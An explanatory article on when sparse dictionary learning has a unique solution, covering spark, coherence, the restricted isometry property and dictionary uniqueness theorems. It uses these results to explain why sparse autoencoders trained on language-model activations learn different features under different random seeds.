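# When sparse dictionary learning has a unique answer, and what that explains about sparse autoencoders that differ between random seeds

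## What does it mean for a sparse dictionary to be identifiable?

Sparse dictionary learning methods represent each data vector as a combination of a few directions, and learn the set of available directions, called the dictionary, from the data. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it except for the order, sign and scale of its directions. Neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers have applied these methods to photographs, sounds and recordings of brain activity since the 1990s. Different algorithms trained on different collections of natural images kept finding the same kind of small striped patch, which suggested that the patches came from the images and not from the algorithm. This was one motive for Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, to work out when data determine a dictionary.

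Researchers now apply the same idea to the internal states of language models, but the results are less consistent. Two training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different dictionaries.

### Activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, d is 768. Individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret because each tends to be large in many unrelated contexts. Directions in the 768-dimensional space may be easier to interpret, and dictionary learning is a way to look for directions that are.

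Sparse dictionary learning models an activation vector x as x ≈ Dz, where the dictionary D is a matrix with d rows and K columns. Each column is called an atom and is normally scaled to length one. The sparse code z has K coefficients, at most k of which are nonzero, and the atoms with nonzero coefficients form its support. A dictionary is overcomplete when K exceeds d. For example, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms on Pythia-160M with k = 40, so each token's vector is approximated by a weighted sum of at most 40 atoms, about 1% of the dictionary.

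Classical methods search for the best code separately for each x, which is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a single pass through a small network. The version that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) takes as its baseline has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),  x̂ = Dz + b.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts all the parameters to lower the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients times a weight λ that the experimenter picks. It drives small coefficients to zero. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input. A latent is one unit of an SAE, together with its row of W and its atom in D. Many researchers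 say "feature" instead, meaning either the latent or the concept they take it to represent.

Training starts from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and kept the data and its order the same. In Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, two runs shared only 30% of their features.

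This matters to anyone who attaches a meaning to a single feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an "ambitious dream" of listing a model's features completely enough to guarantee that the model will not deceive. Anyone pursuing such a list assumes that there is one right list to find. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that more modest uses rest on a similar assumption, because people who steer a model by amplifying one feature, or delete a feature to remove a bias, treat that feature as a well-defined thing in the model.

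Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the assumption on image encoders. Li subtracted one feature's contribution from a layer, recorded the change in the encoder's output, and then did the same with the feature's closest counterpart in an SAE from another seed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the SAE. None passed when Li shuffled the counterparts, so the matching is better than chance, but researchers cannot count on a feature from one seed having the same effect as its counterpart from another. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, conclude that a feature that looks interpretable need not reappear in another run. Automatic labelling can produce plausible explanations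 even for SAEs trained on randomly initialised models.

### Why reconstruction alone leaves the dictionary open

Put N activation vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their codes as the columns of Z. If the model holds exactly, X = DZ. But for any invertible K × K matrix M,

DZ = (DM)(M⁻¹Z).

For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with codes M⁻¹Z reconstructs the data exactly as well as D with codes Z. This gives infinitely many dictionaries that reconstruction error can't distinguish, however much data we have. Sparsity can help tell them apart, because M⁻¹Z will usually have far more nonzero entries than Z.

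A case with two atoms in the plane makes this concrete. Let the atoms be d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), let k = 1, and let the data be x₁ = (2, 0) and x₂ = (0, 4). Each data vector is a multiple of one atom. Now rotate both atoms by 45 degrees, to a₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and a₂ = (−1, 1)/√2. They still have length one and they still reconstruct the data perfectly:

x₁ = √2 a₁ − √2 a₂,  x₂ = 2√2 a₁ + 2√2 a₂.

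With the rotated dictionary, though, each code has two nonzero entries, and k = 1 allows only one. This limit rules out the rotated dictionary and every other dictionary with atoms in new directions. Since x₁ and x₂ are not parallel, they need different atoms, and each atom must lie along its own data vector. The argument doesn't require d₁ and d₂ to be at right angles. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the same proof for k = 1 with any number of atoms, assuming one sample per atom and no two atoms parallel. The proof for larger k needs much more complicated combinatorics.

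Swapping d₁ and d₂ along with their coefficients keeps the codes within the sparsity limit. So does replacing d₁ by −d₁ and its coefficient 2 by −2, or doubling the length of d₁ and halving its coefficient. These are the cases where M is a permutation matrix times an invertible diagonal matrix. Hillar and Sommer also prove that, for any k below K, no other invertible matrix turns *every* k-sparse code into a k-sparse code. Uniqueness therefore depends on which codes the data contain. If the sample had contained only x₁, the second atom could have pointed anywhere.

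Fixing the atoms at length one removes the ambiguity in their scale, and most SAEs allow only nonnegative coefficients, so an atom cannot be replaced by its negative. The order of the atoms is still arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a "shuffled" SAE, which has the same latents as another SAE in a different order. The weight matrices look very different, but the function and the features are the same. To compare two runs, we therefore first pair their atoms one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of each resulting pair is its matched cosine similarity.

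Reordering a dictionary's atoms or flipping their signs is harmless, but it multiplies the number of solutions. *Local identifiability of l1-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) counts at least 2ᴷK! equivalent minima of the L1 criterion for a dictionary of K atoms. That is at least eight minima for two atoms, and a number with more than 14,000 digits for 4,096 atoms.

### Four questions that share one word

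Writers use "identifiable" and "unique" for several claims that can come apart.

Even when the dictionary is known, the code may not be unique. If we add a third atom, d₃ = (1, 1)/√2, to the pair above and allow k = 2, the vector (2, 1) has two exact codes, 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2 d₃. Both have two nonzero entries, so the dictionary alone doesn't determine which to use. Whether this can happen depends on the dictionary's spark and coherence, which measure how close its atoms come to being dependent or parallel. The problem remains when a network computes the codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different atoms on some inputs. Two runs could therefore learn the same atoms but activate different ones on the same input.

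Whether the data determine the dictionary is a separate question, because D and Z are now both unknown. Hillar and Sommer define a dataset as having a unique sparse coding when any other k-sparse coding of it is the same up to a single reordering and rescaling shared by all samples. This definition concerns which codings exist, regardless of whether an algorithm can find them. If the dataset has a unique sparse coding and the dictionary gives each vector only one k-sparse code, then finding the dictionary also determines the codes.

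Even when the sparse dictionary is unique, an algorithm may fail to find it. Dictionary learning is nonconvex, so descent can stop at a poor solution, and Hillar and Sommer's theorems don't cover convergence. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) distinguishes local from global identifiability. If the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 criterion, descent finds it from a good enough starting point, and if it is the only minimum, apart from reorderings and sign changes, any starting point will do. Gribonval and Schnass proved a local result for dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. For the global case, they offered an experiment with 1,000 points in the plane, generated from two nearly perpendicular atoms. A substantial share of the points were not sparse at all. When they mapped the L1 criterion over all pairs of angles, the only minima were the true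 pair and the same pair swapped, so on such data the seed could change only the order and signs of the learned atoms.

Real activation vectors never equal Dz exactly, and a run processes only finitely many of them. Garfinkle and Hillar call a sparse representation stable if any k-sparse coding that nearly reconstructs the data must have nearly the same atoms and codes. Precisely, for any tolerance on the atoms and codes, there is a positive error level such that every k-sparse coding within that error of the clean data matches the original atoms and codes to within the tolerance, after reordering and rescaling. Exact uniqueness is of little use without stability, because a completely different dictionary could fit the data almost as well as the only perfect solution.

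### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

All this assumes that a true dictionary generated the data. For a language model, nobody can inspect such a dictionary, and there may not be one. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, therefore distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A model is statistically identifiable if every training run that reaches the optimum gives the same representation, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches a hidden quantity that produced the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but not the reverse. Song and colleagues make the same distinction using one score, the average absolute cosine similarity between matched dictionary elements. They compute it between two learned dictionaries for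 the statistical kind and, in synthetic experiments, between a learned dictionary and the known true one for the structural kind.

For SAEs, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello adopt the statistical sense, which needs no access to the truth. Take two k-sparse SAEs, trained independently on data from the same distribution, with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE model is nearly identifiable, in the limit of infinite data, if there are error levels ε_z and ε_D and a signed permutation matrix Π such that

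‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖₂ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D.

A signed permutation matrix reorders entries and may flip their signs. The definition requires that, after one such relabelling of the second SAE's latents, the two SAEs give nearly the same code to almost every input and have nearly the same atoms. The same Π must work for both codes and atoms, so similar dictionaries alone are not enough. Any two bounded SAEs meet the definition if ε_z and ε_D are large enough, so it is more useful as a scale of how small these errors can be than as a yes-or-no test.

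### What follows when two runs disagree

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, state the link between identifiability and agreement as a theorem. They compare an SAE trained on a full dataset with one trained on a random fraction of it, and assume the following:

- both runs have the same objective;
- the loss on the sample converges to the loss on the whole distribution as data accumulate;
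- training approaches the minimum of the sample loss;
- all minimisers of the distribution-wide loss share one set of encoder and decoder directions, up to reordering.

Then the distance between the two SAEs' directions, after the best reordering, goes to zero as the data grow, because both runs approach minimisers and those minimisers coincide. The same argument applies to two seeds on identical data, and it is simpler there because both runs minimise the same sample loss.

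If two seeds still disagree, at least one of the theorem's premises has failed. There may be too little data, some runs may miss the loss's single best dictionary, or the loss may have several equally good dictionaries that are not reorderings of each other. We cannot tell from the disagreement alone which premise failed. In particular, we cannot conclude that the model has no true features, since poor optimisation could also produce the disagreement.

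If training runs agree poorly, the method does not reliably recover the true dictionary. Distances between dictionaries obey the triangle inequality, so if two runs are 2ε apart, at least one of them is at least ε from the true dictionary, whatever that dictionary is.

Agreement between runs proves much less, because it sometimes comes from a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, began from the same seed, and they suspect that this contributed to the close matches other researchers had found between SAEs on adjacent layers. Runs can also agree because the same wrong answer minimises the loss every time. Suppose two perpendicular atoms of length one, d₁ and d₂, always appear together, each with coefficient 1. The true code then has an L1 penalty of 2, but a single merged atom, (d₁ + d₂)/√2, reconstructs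 the same vectors with coefficient √2, a penalty of about 1.41. Every run that minimises the loss will therefore merge the pair, whatever its seed.

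## When does a fixed dictionary give a vector only one sparse code?

Suppose the dictionary D is fixed and we want the code of a vector x. If D is overcomplete and its atoms span the space, x has infinitely many codes, because there are more coefficients than equations. Allowing at most k nonzero entries rules out most of these codes. Whether only one remains depends on which small groups of atoms are linearly dependent. A group is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of its atoms, with weights not all zero, is the zero vector.

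### Spark and the uniqueness theorem

The spark of D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Two parallel atoms give a spark of 2. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark of an overcomplete dictionary is at most d + 1. Spark differs from rank, which is the size of the largest independent set of columns. One small dependent set of columns makes the spark small, even when the rank is high. For example, a dictionary of 100 perpendicular atoms in 100 dimensions, plus a copy of one of them, has rank 100 but spark 2.

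David Donoho and Michael Elad coined the term "spark" in 2003 and used it to show when a sparse code must be unique. In *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, Lu (2026) proves that every vector has at most one k-sparse code if and only if spark(D) > 2k.

Suppose first that the spark exceeds 2k, and that x has two k-sparse codes z and z′. Then D(z − z′) = x − x = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, because each code has at most k. If any entry were nonzero, the corresponding atoms would form a linearly dependent set of at most 2k atoms, which is impossible when the spark exceeds 2k. So z = z′.

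If the spark is 2k or less, there is a nonzero vector n with at most 2k nonzero entries and Dn = 0. We can split those entries into two groups of at most k. Let z contain the first group and z′ the second with its signs reversed. Then n = z − z′, so Dz = Dz′, and the vector Dz has two different k-sparse codes, z and z′.

The atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2 illustrate both directions. No two of them are parallel, but d₁ + d₂ − √2 d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. One-sparse codes are unique because 3 > 2. For two-sparse codes to be unique, the spark would have to exceed 4, which is impossible in the plane. The two codes of (2, 1) given earlier, 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2 d₃, differ by (1, 1, −√2), the weights in the dependency.

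We can also use the theorem to confirm that a code is the sparsest one for its vector. If a code has fewer than spark(D)/2 nonzero entries, every other code of the same vector has more. For example, if the spark is 101 and a code has 30 nonzero entries, every other code has at least 71. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, call it surprising that we can check this, because in most combinatorial problems we can only hope to check that no small change improves a solution.

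High sparks are common. For example, if we draw the entries of D independently from a Gaussian distribution, the spark is d + 1 with probability 1, so every code with at most d/2 nonzero entries is unique.

### Coherence as a substitute for spark

The spark of a particular dictionary is hard to compute, so it's useful to have a lower bound that is easy. The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. It satisfies

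spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

To see why, take p dependent atoms of length one, with weights c₁, …, c_p, and number them so that c₁ is the largest weight in absolute value. The weighted sum is zero, so its inner product with d₁ is zero too:

c₁ = −(c₂⟨d₁, d₂⟩ + … + c_p⟨d₁, d_p⟩).

Each inner product is at most μ in absolute value and each weight at most |c₁|, so the right-hand side is at most (p − 1)μ|c₁|. Dividing by |c₁| gives 1 ≤ (p − 1)μ, or p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. Combined with the spark theorem, this means that k-sparse codes are unique whenever

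k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Donoho and Xiaoming Huo had earlier found this condition for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases, and Rémi Gribonval and Morten Nielsen proved it for every dictionary, according to the history in Tropp (2010), *The Sparsity Gap*. For the three atoms above, μ = 1/√2, so the spark is at least 2.41. The spark is a whole number, so it must be at least 3, and here it is exactly 3.

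We cannot make μ as small as we like, because K atoms in d dimensions can only stay so far apart. The Welch bound is

μ ≥ √((K − d)/(d(K − 1))).

For three atoms in the plane, the lower bound on μ is 1/2, and atoms 120 degrees apart achieve it. Once K reaches 2d, μ is at least about 0.7/√d, so the coherence condition can't guarantee uniqueness for k much above 0.7√d. With 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, the condition guarantees unique codes only up to k = 7, even at the lowest possible coherence, while a generic dictionary of that size has unique codes up to k = 50. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the size that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained with k = 40, the coherence condition guarantees uniqueness up to k = 15 at best.

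Part of this gap arises because μ depends only on the closest pair of atoms. Kuppinger, Durisi and Bölcskei (2011), in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets*, note that dictionaries with the same coherence range from those where every pair of atoms is equally close to those where only one pair reaches the maximum. One pair with cosine similarity 0.99 lowers the guarantee to k = 1 for the whole dictionary, even if all the other atoms are nearly perpendicular.

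For some dictionaries, though, the square-root limit is real. In four dimensions, take the coordinate vectors e₁, …, e₄ together with four perpendicular vectors whose entries are all ±1/2, including h₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and h₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. The coherence is 1/2, which is very low for eight atoms in so small a space. But

(1, 0, 1, 0) = e₁ + e₃ = h₁ + h₂,

so two-sparse codes are not unique. Eight generic atoms in four dimensions would have a spark of 5, and their two-sparse codes would be unique. Tropp gives the general version of this example. Whenever d is a perfect square, a row of evenly spaced spikes is a sum of √d spikes and also a sum of √d sine waves.

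Vectors like this are rare. Tropp considers codes whose k atoms are chosen uniformly at random from the dictionary and whose coefficients come from a continuous distribution. If the atoms are spread evenly over the space and μ is below a constant divided by log K, then with high probability such a code is the unique sparsest one for its vector, for k up to a constant times d/log K. This limit is far above √d when d is large. The result assumes that the atoms are chosen at random, so it does not cover data in which certain atoms tend to appear together.

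Another of Tropp's theorems applies to any linearly independent set of atoms, as long as the coefficients are generic. If μ is at most 1/√d and a code uses at most d/3 atoms, then any other code of the same vector with the same number of atoms shares at least half of them, even where uniqueness is not guaranteed.

### What changes when the vector contains noise

Spark only concerns codes that reconstruct a vector exactly. Take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (cos 0.01, sin 0.01) in the plane. The first and third are about half a degree apart, but no two are parallel, so the spark is 3, the highest possible. The vector (1, 0) has a unique one-sparse code, which uses the first atom. Using the third atom instead gives a reconstruction error of only 0.01, so noise of 1% is enough to change which atom is active.

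The restricted isometry property (RIP) excludes such dictionaries. D satisfies it at sparsity s with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s nonzero entries. Write δₛ for the smallest δ that works. A small δₛ means that D nearly preserves the length of every s-sparse vector.

Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ both reconstruct x with error at most ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so

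√(1 − δ₂ₖ) ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖D(z − z′)‖ ≤ 2ε,

and therefore ‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ). If δ₂ₖ is 0.5, the codes differ by less than 3ε. For the nearly parallel atoms above, δ₂ is about 0.99995 and the bound is about 283ε, which is too weak to be useful. Setting ε = 0 gives z = z′, so any dictionary with δ₂ₖ < 1 also has unique k-sparse codes.

Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) point out in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* that only the left-hand inequality of the RIP matters in this argument. They also prove that when spark(D) > 2k, there is a c > 0 such that ‖Dz‖² ≥ c‖z‖² for every 2k-sparse z. This c can still be tiny, and the RIP adds a useful lower bound on it.

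Low coherence also protects against noise. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, observe that sparse coding is unstable in general, and show that it can be stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. In the bound that Bruckstein and colleagues give, (2k − 1)μ takes the place of δ₂ₖ:

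‖z − z′‖² ≤ 4ε²/(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

The denominator is positive exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, which is the same condition that guarantees uniqueness. As k approaches this threshold, the denominator approaches zero and the bound grows without limit.

The RIP also makes the code easier to find. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, but if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41), choosing the exact code with the smallest L1 norm recovers every k-sparse code. Minimizing the L1 norm is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

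Bruckstein and colleagues showed experimentally how much these guarantees can differ. They drew a random Gaussian dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, built vectors from random sparse codes, and tried to recover the codes by L1 minimization and by a greedy method that adds one atom at a time, with 100 trials at each sparsity level. The spark was 101, so codes were unique up to k = 50. The coherence was 0.424, so the coherence theorem guaranteed success only for k = 1. In practice, both methods succeeded up to k = 26. The researchers then added noise with a tenth of the vector's length and counted a trial as a success if the error in the code was no larger than the noise. By this measure, both methods still did well up to about k = 15.

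### Why nobody can simply check

For a dictionary of this size, computing the coherence takes 19,900 comparisons, one for each pair of atoms. Checking the RIP for five-sparse codes by brute force means examining all of the about 2 × 10¹⁶ sets of ten atoms.

Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every matrix unless P = NP. They start from a standard NP-complete problem, deciding whether a network contains q points that are all linked to each other. They then build a matrix with one column for each link in the network. Its smallest dependent set has q(q − 1)/2 columns if the network contains such a group, and more if it does not, so a fast way to compute the spark would also solve the network problem. They also show that it is NP-hard to compute the best RIP constant, or even to verify that a matrix satisfies the RIP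 with a given constant. Deciding whether a matrix has the maximum spark of d + 1 is also NP-hard.

These results concern the worst case, and some dictionaries are easy to settle. We can prove that the codes are unique if the coherence is low enough, or that they are not if we happen to find a small dependent set of atoms. The remaining dictionaries are hard because proving uniqueness would require showing that no such set exists.

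Theorists therefore usually assume a high spark or the RIP, or prove it for random matrices. With high probability, a Gaussian matrix satisfies the RIP for k up to a small fraction of d that depends on K/d. This result doesn't apply to a dictionary learned by an SAE, because training doesn't draw atoms independently at random. A weaker version of the RIP covers only the supports that occur in the data, so there are fewer sets of atoms to check.

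### Nonnegative coefficients

ReLU and TopK SAEs normally allow only nonnegative coefficients, which rules out some alternative codes. If D contains both d₁ and −d₁, its coherence is 1 and its spark is 2. With signed coefficients, even one-sparse codes are not unique, because 2d₁ is also −2 times the atom −d₁. Requiring nonnegative coefficients excludes the second code. Each atom then covers only a ray, so the two latents can represent opposite things without ambiguity. For one-sparse codes, only atoms that point in nearly the same direction are easy to confuse, so the largest positive cosine similarity is a better indicator of ambiguity than μ.

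The spark proof adapts to nonnegative codes. If z and z′ are nonnegative k-sparse codes of the same vector, then n = z − z′ satisfies Dn = 0 and has at most k positive and at most k negative entries. Conversely, any nonzero n with these properties gives two different codes of the same vector: its positive entries, and its negative entries with their signs reversed. Nonnegative k-sparse codes are therefore unique exactly when no such nonzero n exists. This condition is weaker than spark(D) > 2k because it allows a dependency among 2k or fewer columns if more than k of its weights have the same sign.

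The three atoms at 120 degrees, a₁, a₂ and a₃, show the difference that nonnegativity can make. Their only dependency, up to scale, is a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, whose weights all have the same sign. Signed two-sparse codes are not unique, since the spark is 3. Nonnegative two-sparse codes are unique, because the three atoms divide the plane into three sectors and every vector lies in one sector or on the ray between two. If we replace a₃ by −a₃, nonnegative codes are no longer unique, because a₁ + a₂ equals the new atom. Flipping an atom can therefore change whether nonnegative codes are unique, even though it changes neither spark nor coherence. Nonnegativity does not always help, since both codes of (2, 1) in the earlier example were already nonnegative.

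Opposite atoms can give a vector more than one nonnegative code once k is 2 or more. For example, 3d₁ is also 4 times d₁ plus 1 times −d₁. Subtracting the smaller coefficient, 1, from both leaves the reconstruction unchanged, switches off one latent and lowers the L1 penalty from 5 to 3. The sparsest code therefore never uses both members of an opposite pair. If we exclude codes that do, we can merge each pair into a single atom with a signed coefficient and apply the ordinary spark theorem to the smaller dictionary.

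Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008), in *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique*, prove a stronger result for certain dictionaries. If x has a sufficiently sparse nonnegative code, that code is its only nonnegative code, even among codes that use more atoms. The theorem requires some weighted sum of the rows of D to have only positive entries, which means that all the atoms lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. This rules out any dictionary with an opposite pair of atoms. It also rules out the three atoms at 120 degrees, where adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves x unchanged.

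## When do the data determine the dictionary itself?

In dictionary learning, both the dictionary and the codes are unknown. Suppose that X = DZ exactly, that D has K atoms, and that every code in Z has at most k nonzero entries. D is identifiable if every K-column matrix that can also represent each data vector exactly, with at most k nonzero entries per code, is a copy of D with its columns reordered and rescaled.

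The dictionary is easy to identify when each atom sometimes appears alone in a sample. Georgiev and Cichocki (2004), in *Sparseness Theorems and Sparse Representation of Signals*, assume that each atom appears alone in at least two samples, and that a sample with two or more active atoms is never parallel to another sample. The atoms are then exactly the directions that occur more than once, and we can count them without knowing K in advance. If atoms never appear alone, we have to infer their directions from samples that mix them.

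### Atoms as intersections of subspaces

With three independent atoms in three dimensions and k = 2, every sample lies in one of three planes, each spanned by two atoms. Any two of these planes meet in a line along the atom they share, so if we can find the planes from the data, we can find the atoms.

*Sparse component analysis and blind source separation of underdetermined mixtures* (Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki, 2005) gives conditions under which X determines both D and Z. *Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform* (Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki, 2004) states a theorem of this kind for codes with up to d − 1 nonzero entries. The theorem requires every d atoms to be linearly independent and every combination of d − 1 atoms to occur in "sufficiently many" samples. The samples then fill out a set of hyperplanes, and the atoms lie where the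 hyperplanes intersect.

Every vector is guaranteed a unique code only up to a sparsity of about d/2, far below d − 1. But Theis and colleagues' second theorem shows that almost every vector with a code of sparsity d − 1 has only one such code. The data can therefore determine a dictionary even if a few exceptional vectors have two codes.

They tested the method on 1,000 samples built from four atoms in three dimensions, with two atoms active at a time, so the samples lie in six planes. The algorithm counts how many samples lie on each plane in a fine grid of candidates, keeps the six best and intersects them. The recovered dictionary had an error of 0.040, where zero is a perfect match. Adding 1% noise raised the error to 0.12, but replacing 80% of the samples with random outliers left it at 0.040.

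Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, found that a widely used version of the theorem is wrong about how many samples are "sufficiently many". For a square dictionary, that version requires d samples on each hyperplane, with any d − 1 of them linearly independent. Their counterexample for d = 3 starts from two different dictionaries, each with three planes. The planes of the first cross the planes of the second in nine lines. With one sample on each line, each of the six planes contains three samples, and both dictionaries give every sample a two-sparse code.

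A tenth sample, placed on one of the first dictionary's planes, removes the ambiguity. That plane now contains four samples in different directions, and any other plane can contain at most one of them. Another dictionary's three planes can therefore cover all four samples only if one of those planes is the same as the original. Samples drawn at random on the planes would form the nine-line pattern with probability zero, so the counterexample matters for guarantees that hold with certainty and much less for typical data.

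### From every support to a few well-chosen ones

In *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (2006), Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a uniqueness theorem for general k. It assumes that every code has exactly k nonzero entries, with k < spark(D)/2. Each of the C(K, k) possible supports (the ways to choose k atoms from K) must occur in at least k + 1 samples. Any k + 1 codes with the same support must span k dimensions, and any k + 1 codes with different supports must span k + 1 dimensions.

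The theorem assumes that the rival dictionary and its codes also meet these conditions, so it does not rule out a rival that violates them and still fits the data. Cohen and Gillis also object to the requirement that no k-dimensional subspace contains k + 1 samples by accident. They accept that this requirement is mild in practice but say it comes close to assuming uniqueness from the start.

Hillar and Sommer remove every condition on the rival dictionary except its size and the sparsity of its codes. They still assume k < spark(D)/2 and still need samples from every support, now k·C(K, k) from each. The codes for each support must be in general position, meaning that any k of them are linearly independent. They also construct a single set of codes that works for every dictionary with a high enough spark.

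Real data are unlikely to contain every combination of k atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar showed that a much smaller family of supports is enough if it has the singleton intersection property, meaning that for each atom, the supports that contain it have no other atom in common.

For example, we can arrange 16 atoms in a circle and use the 16 runs of three consecutive atoms as supports. Atom 5 is then the only atom in all three of {3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} and {5, 6, 7}. For k = 4, we could instead arrange the atoms in a 4 × 4 grid and use the four rows and four columns as supports. Each atom is the only one in both its row and its column, so these eight supports are enough.

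Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires a family of supports of size k that has this property and in which every atom belongs to the same number r of supports. In the circle r = 3, and in the grid r = 2. Each support needs more than (k − 1)·C(K, k) samples with codes in general position. The theorem also weakens the spark condition, requiring only that the atoms in the union of any two supports in the family be linearly independent.

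### Why no rival dictionary can fit

The proof has the same geometry as the three planes. The version here is for exact data.

The samples with a given support S lie in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by the atoms in S, and any k of these samples span it. A rival dictionary B has C(K, k) possible supports. Since more than (k − 1)·C(K, k) samples have support S, at least k of them must share a support S′ in B. Those k samples span the subspace of S and also lie in the subspace of S′, which has at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces must be the same. The same argument applies to every support in the family, so B must reproduce all of their subspaces.

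The next step is to intersect the subspaces. If a vector lies in the subspaces of two supports, it has a code on each. The atoms in the two supports are independent, so the two codes must be equal, and the vector uses only atoms that both supports contain. The same holds for any number of supports. By the singleton intersection property, the supports that contain atom i have only that atom in common, so their subspaces intersect in the line through dᵢ.

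We still have to show that the rival's atoms lie on these lines. Each of the K atoms of D belongs to r supports, so there are Kr memberships in total, and the corresponding rival supports also have Kr. No rival atom can belong to more than r of these rival supports. If one did, more than r subspaces would share a line, so more than r supports would share an atom of D, which is impossible. Since the K rival atoms have Kr memberships in total, each must belong to exactly r supports.

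The r subspaces that contain a given rival atom share a line, so the matching supports of D share an atom dᵢ. These supports are the only ones that contain dᵢ, and their subspaces intersect only in the line through dᵢ, so the rival atom is a multiple of dᵢ. Two rival atoms can't both be multiples of dᵢ, because they would belong to the same rival supports, whose atoms are independent. The rival's atoms therefore match those of D one to one.

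Hillar and Sommer derive the lines more gradually. They intersect subspaces whose supports differ in one atom, which lowers the dimension from k to k − 1, and repeat this until only lines remain.

### Atoms that always appear together

The proof fails if two atoms are active in exactly the same samples, because every support that contains one also contains the other. Intersecting the subspaces then never isolates either atom, and the data really do leave them undetermined. Suppose d₁ and d₂ always appear together, with coefficients that vary independently. Any two independent directions in their plane fit equally well. With a = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and b = (d₁ − d₂)/√2, for instance,

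3d₁ + d₂ = 2√2 a + √2 b.

Both codes have two nonzero entries. The same is true for every other combination of d₁ and d₂, except those that need only one of a and b. More samples of this kind would still determine only the plane, not the two atoms in it.

A one-way dependence is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that d₁ never appears without d₂, although d₂ often appears without d₁. For any number t,

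z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = z₁(d₁ + t d₂) + (z₂ − t z₁)d₂.

If z₁ = 0, the code doesn't change. If z₁ is nonzero, d₂ was already active, so the new code has no more nonzero entries than the old one. We can therefore replace d₁ by d₁ + t d₂ without making any code less sparse. So the singleton intersection property is necessary, because some atom is not identifiable if the supports in the data lack it.

Requiring nonnegative coefficients doesn't make the dictionary unique, because if t is negative, z₂ − t z₁ is nonnegative whenever z₁ and z₂ are. An L1 penalty may single out one of these dictionaries, but not necessarily the one that generated the data.

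### How many samples are enough

With 16 atoms and k = 3, there are C(16, 3) = 560 possible supports. Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires 3 × 560 = 1,680 samples per support, or 3 × 560² = 940,800 in total. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, applied to the 16 runs in the circle, requires 2 × 560 + 1 = 1,121 samples per support, or 17,936 in total. Most of the reduction comes from using 16 supports instead of 560.

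| Theorem | Condition on the dictionary | Supports | Sufficient samples | K = 16, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | k < spark/2, for D and the rival | all | (k + 1)·C(K, k) | 2,240 |
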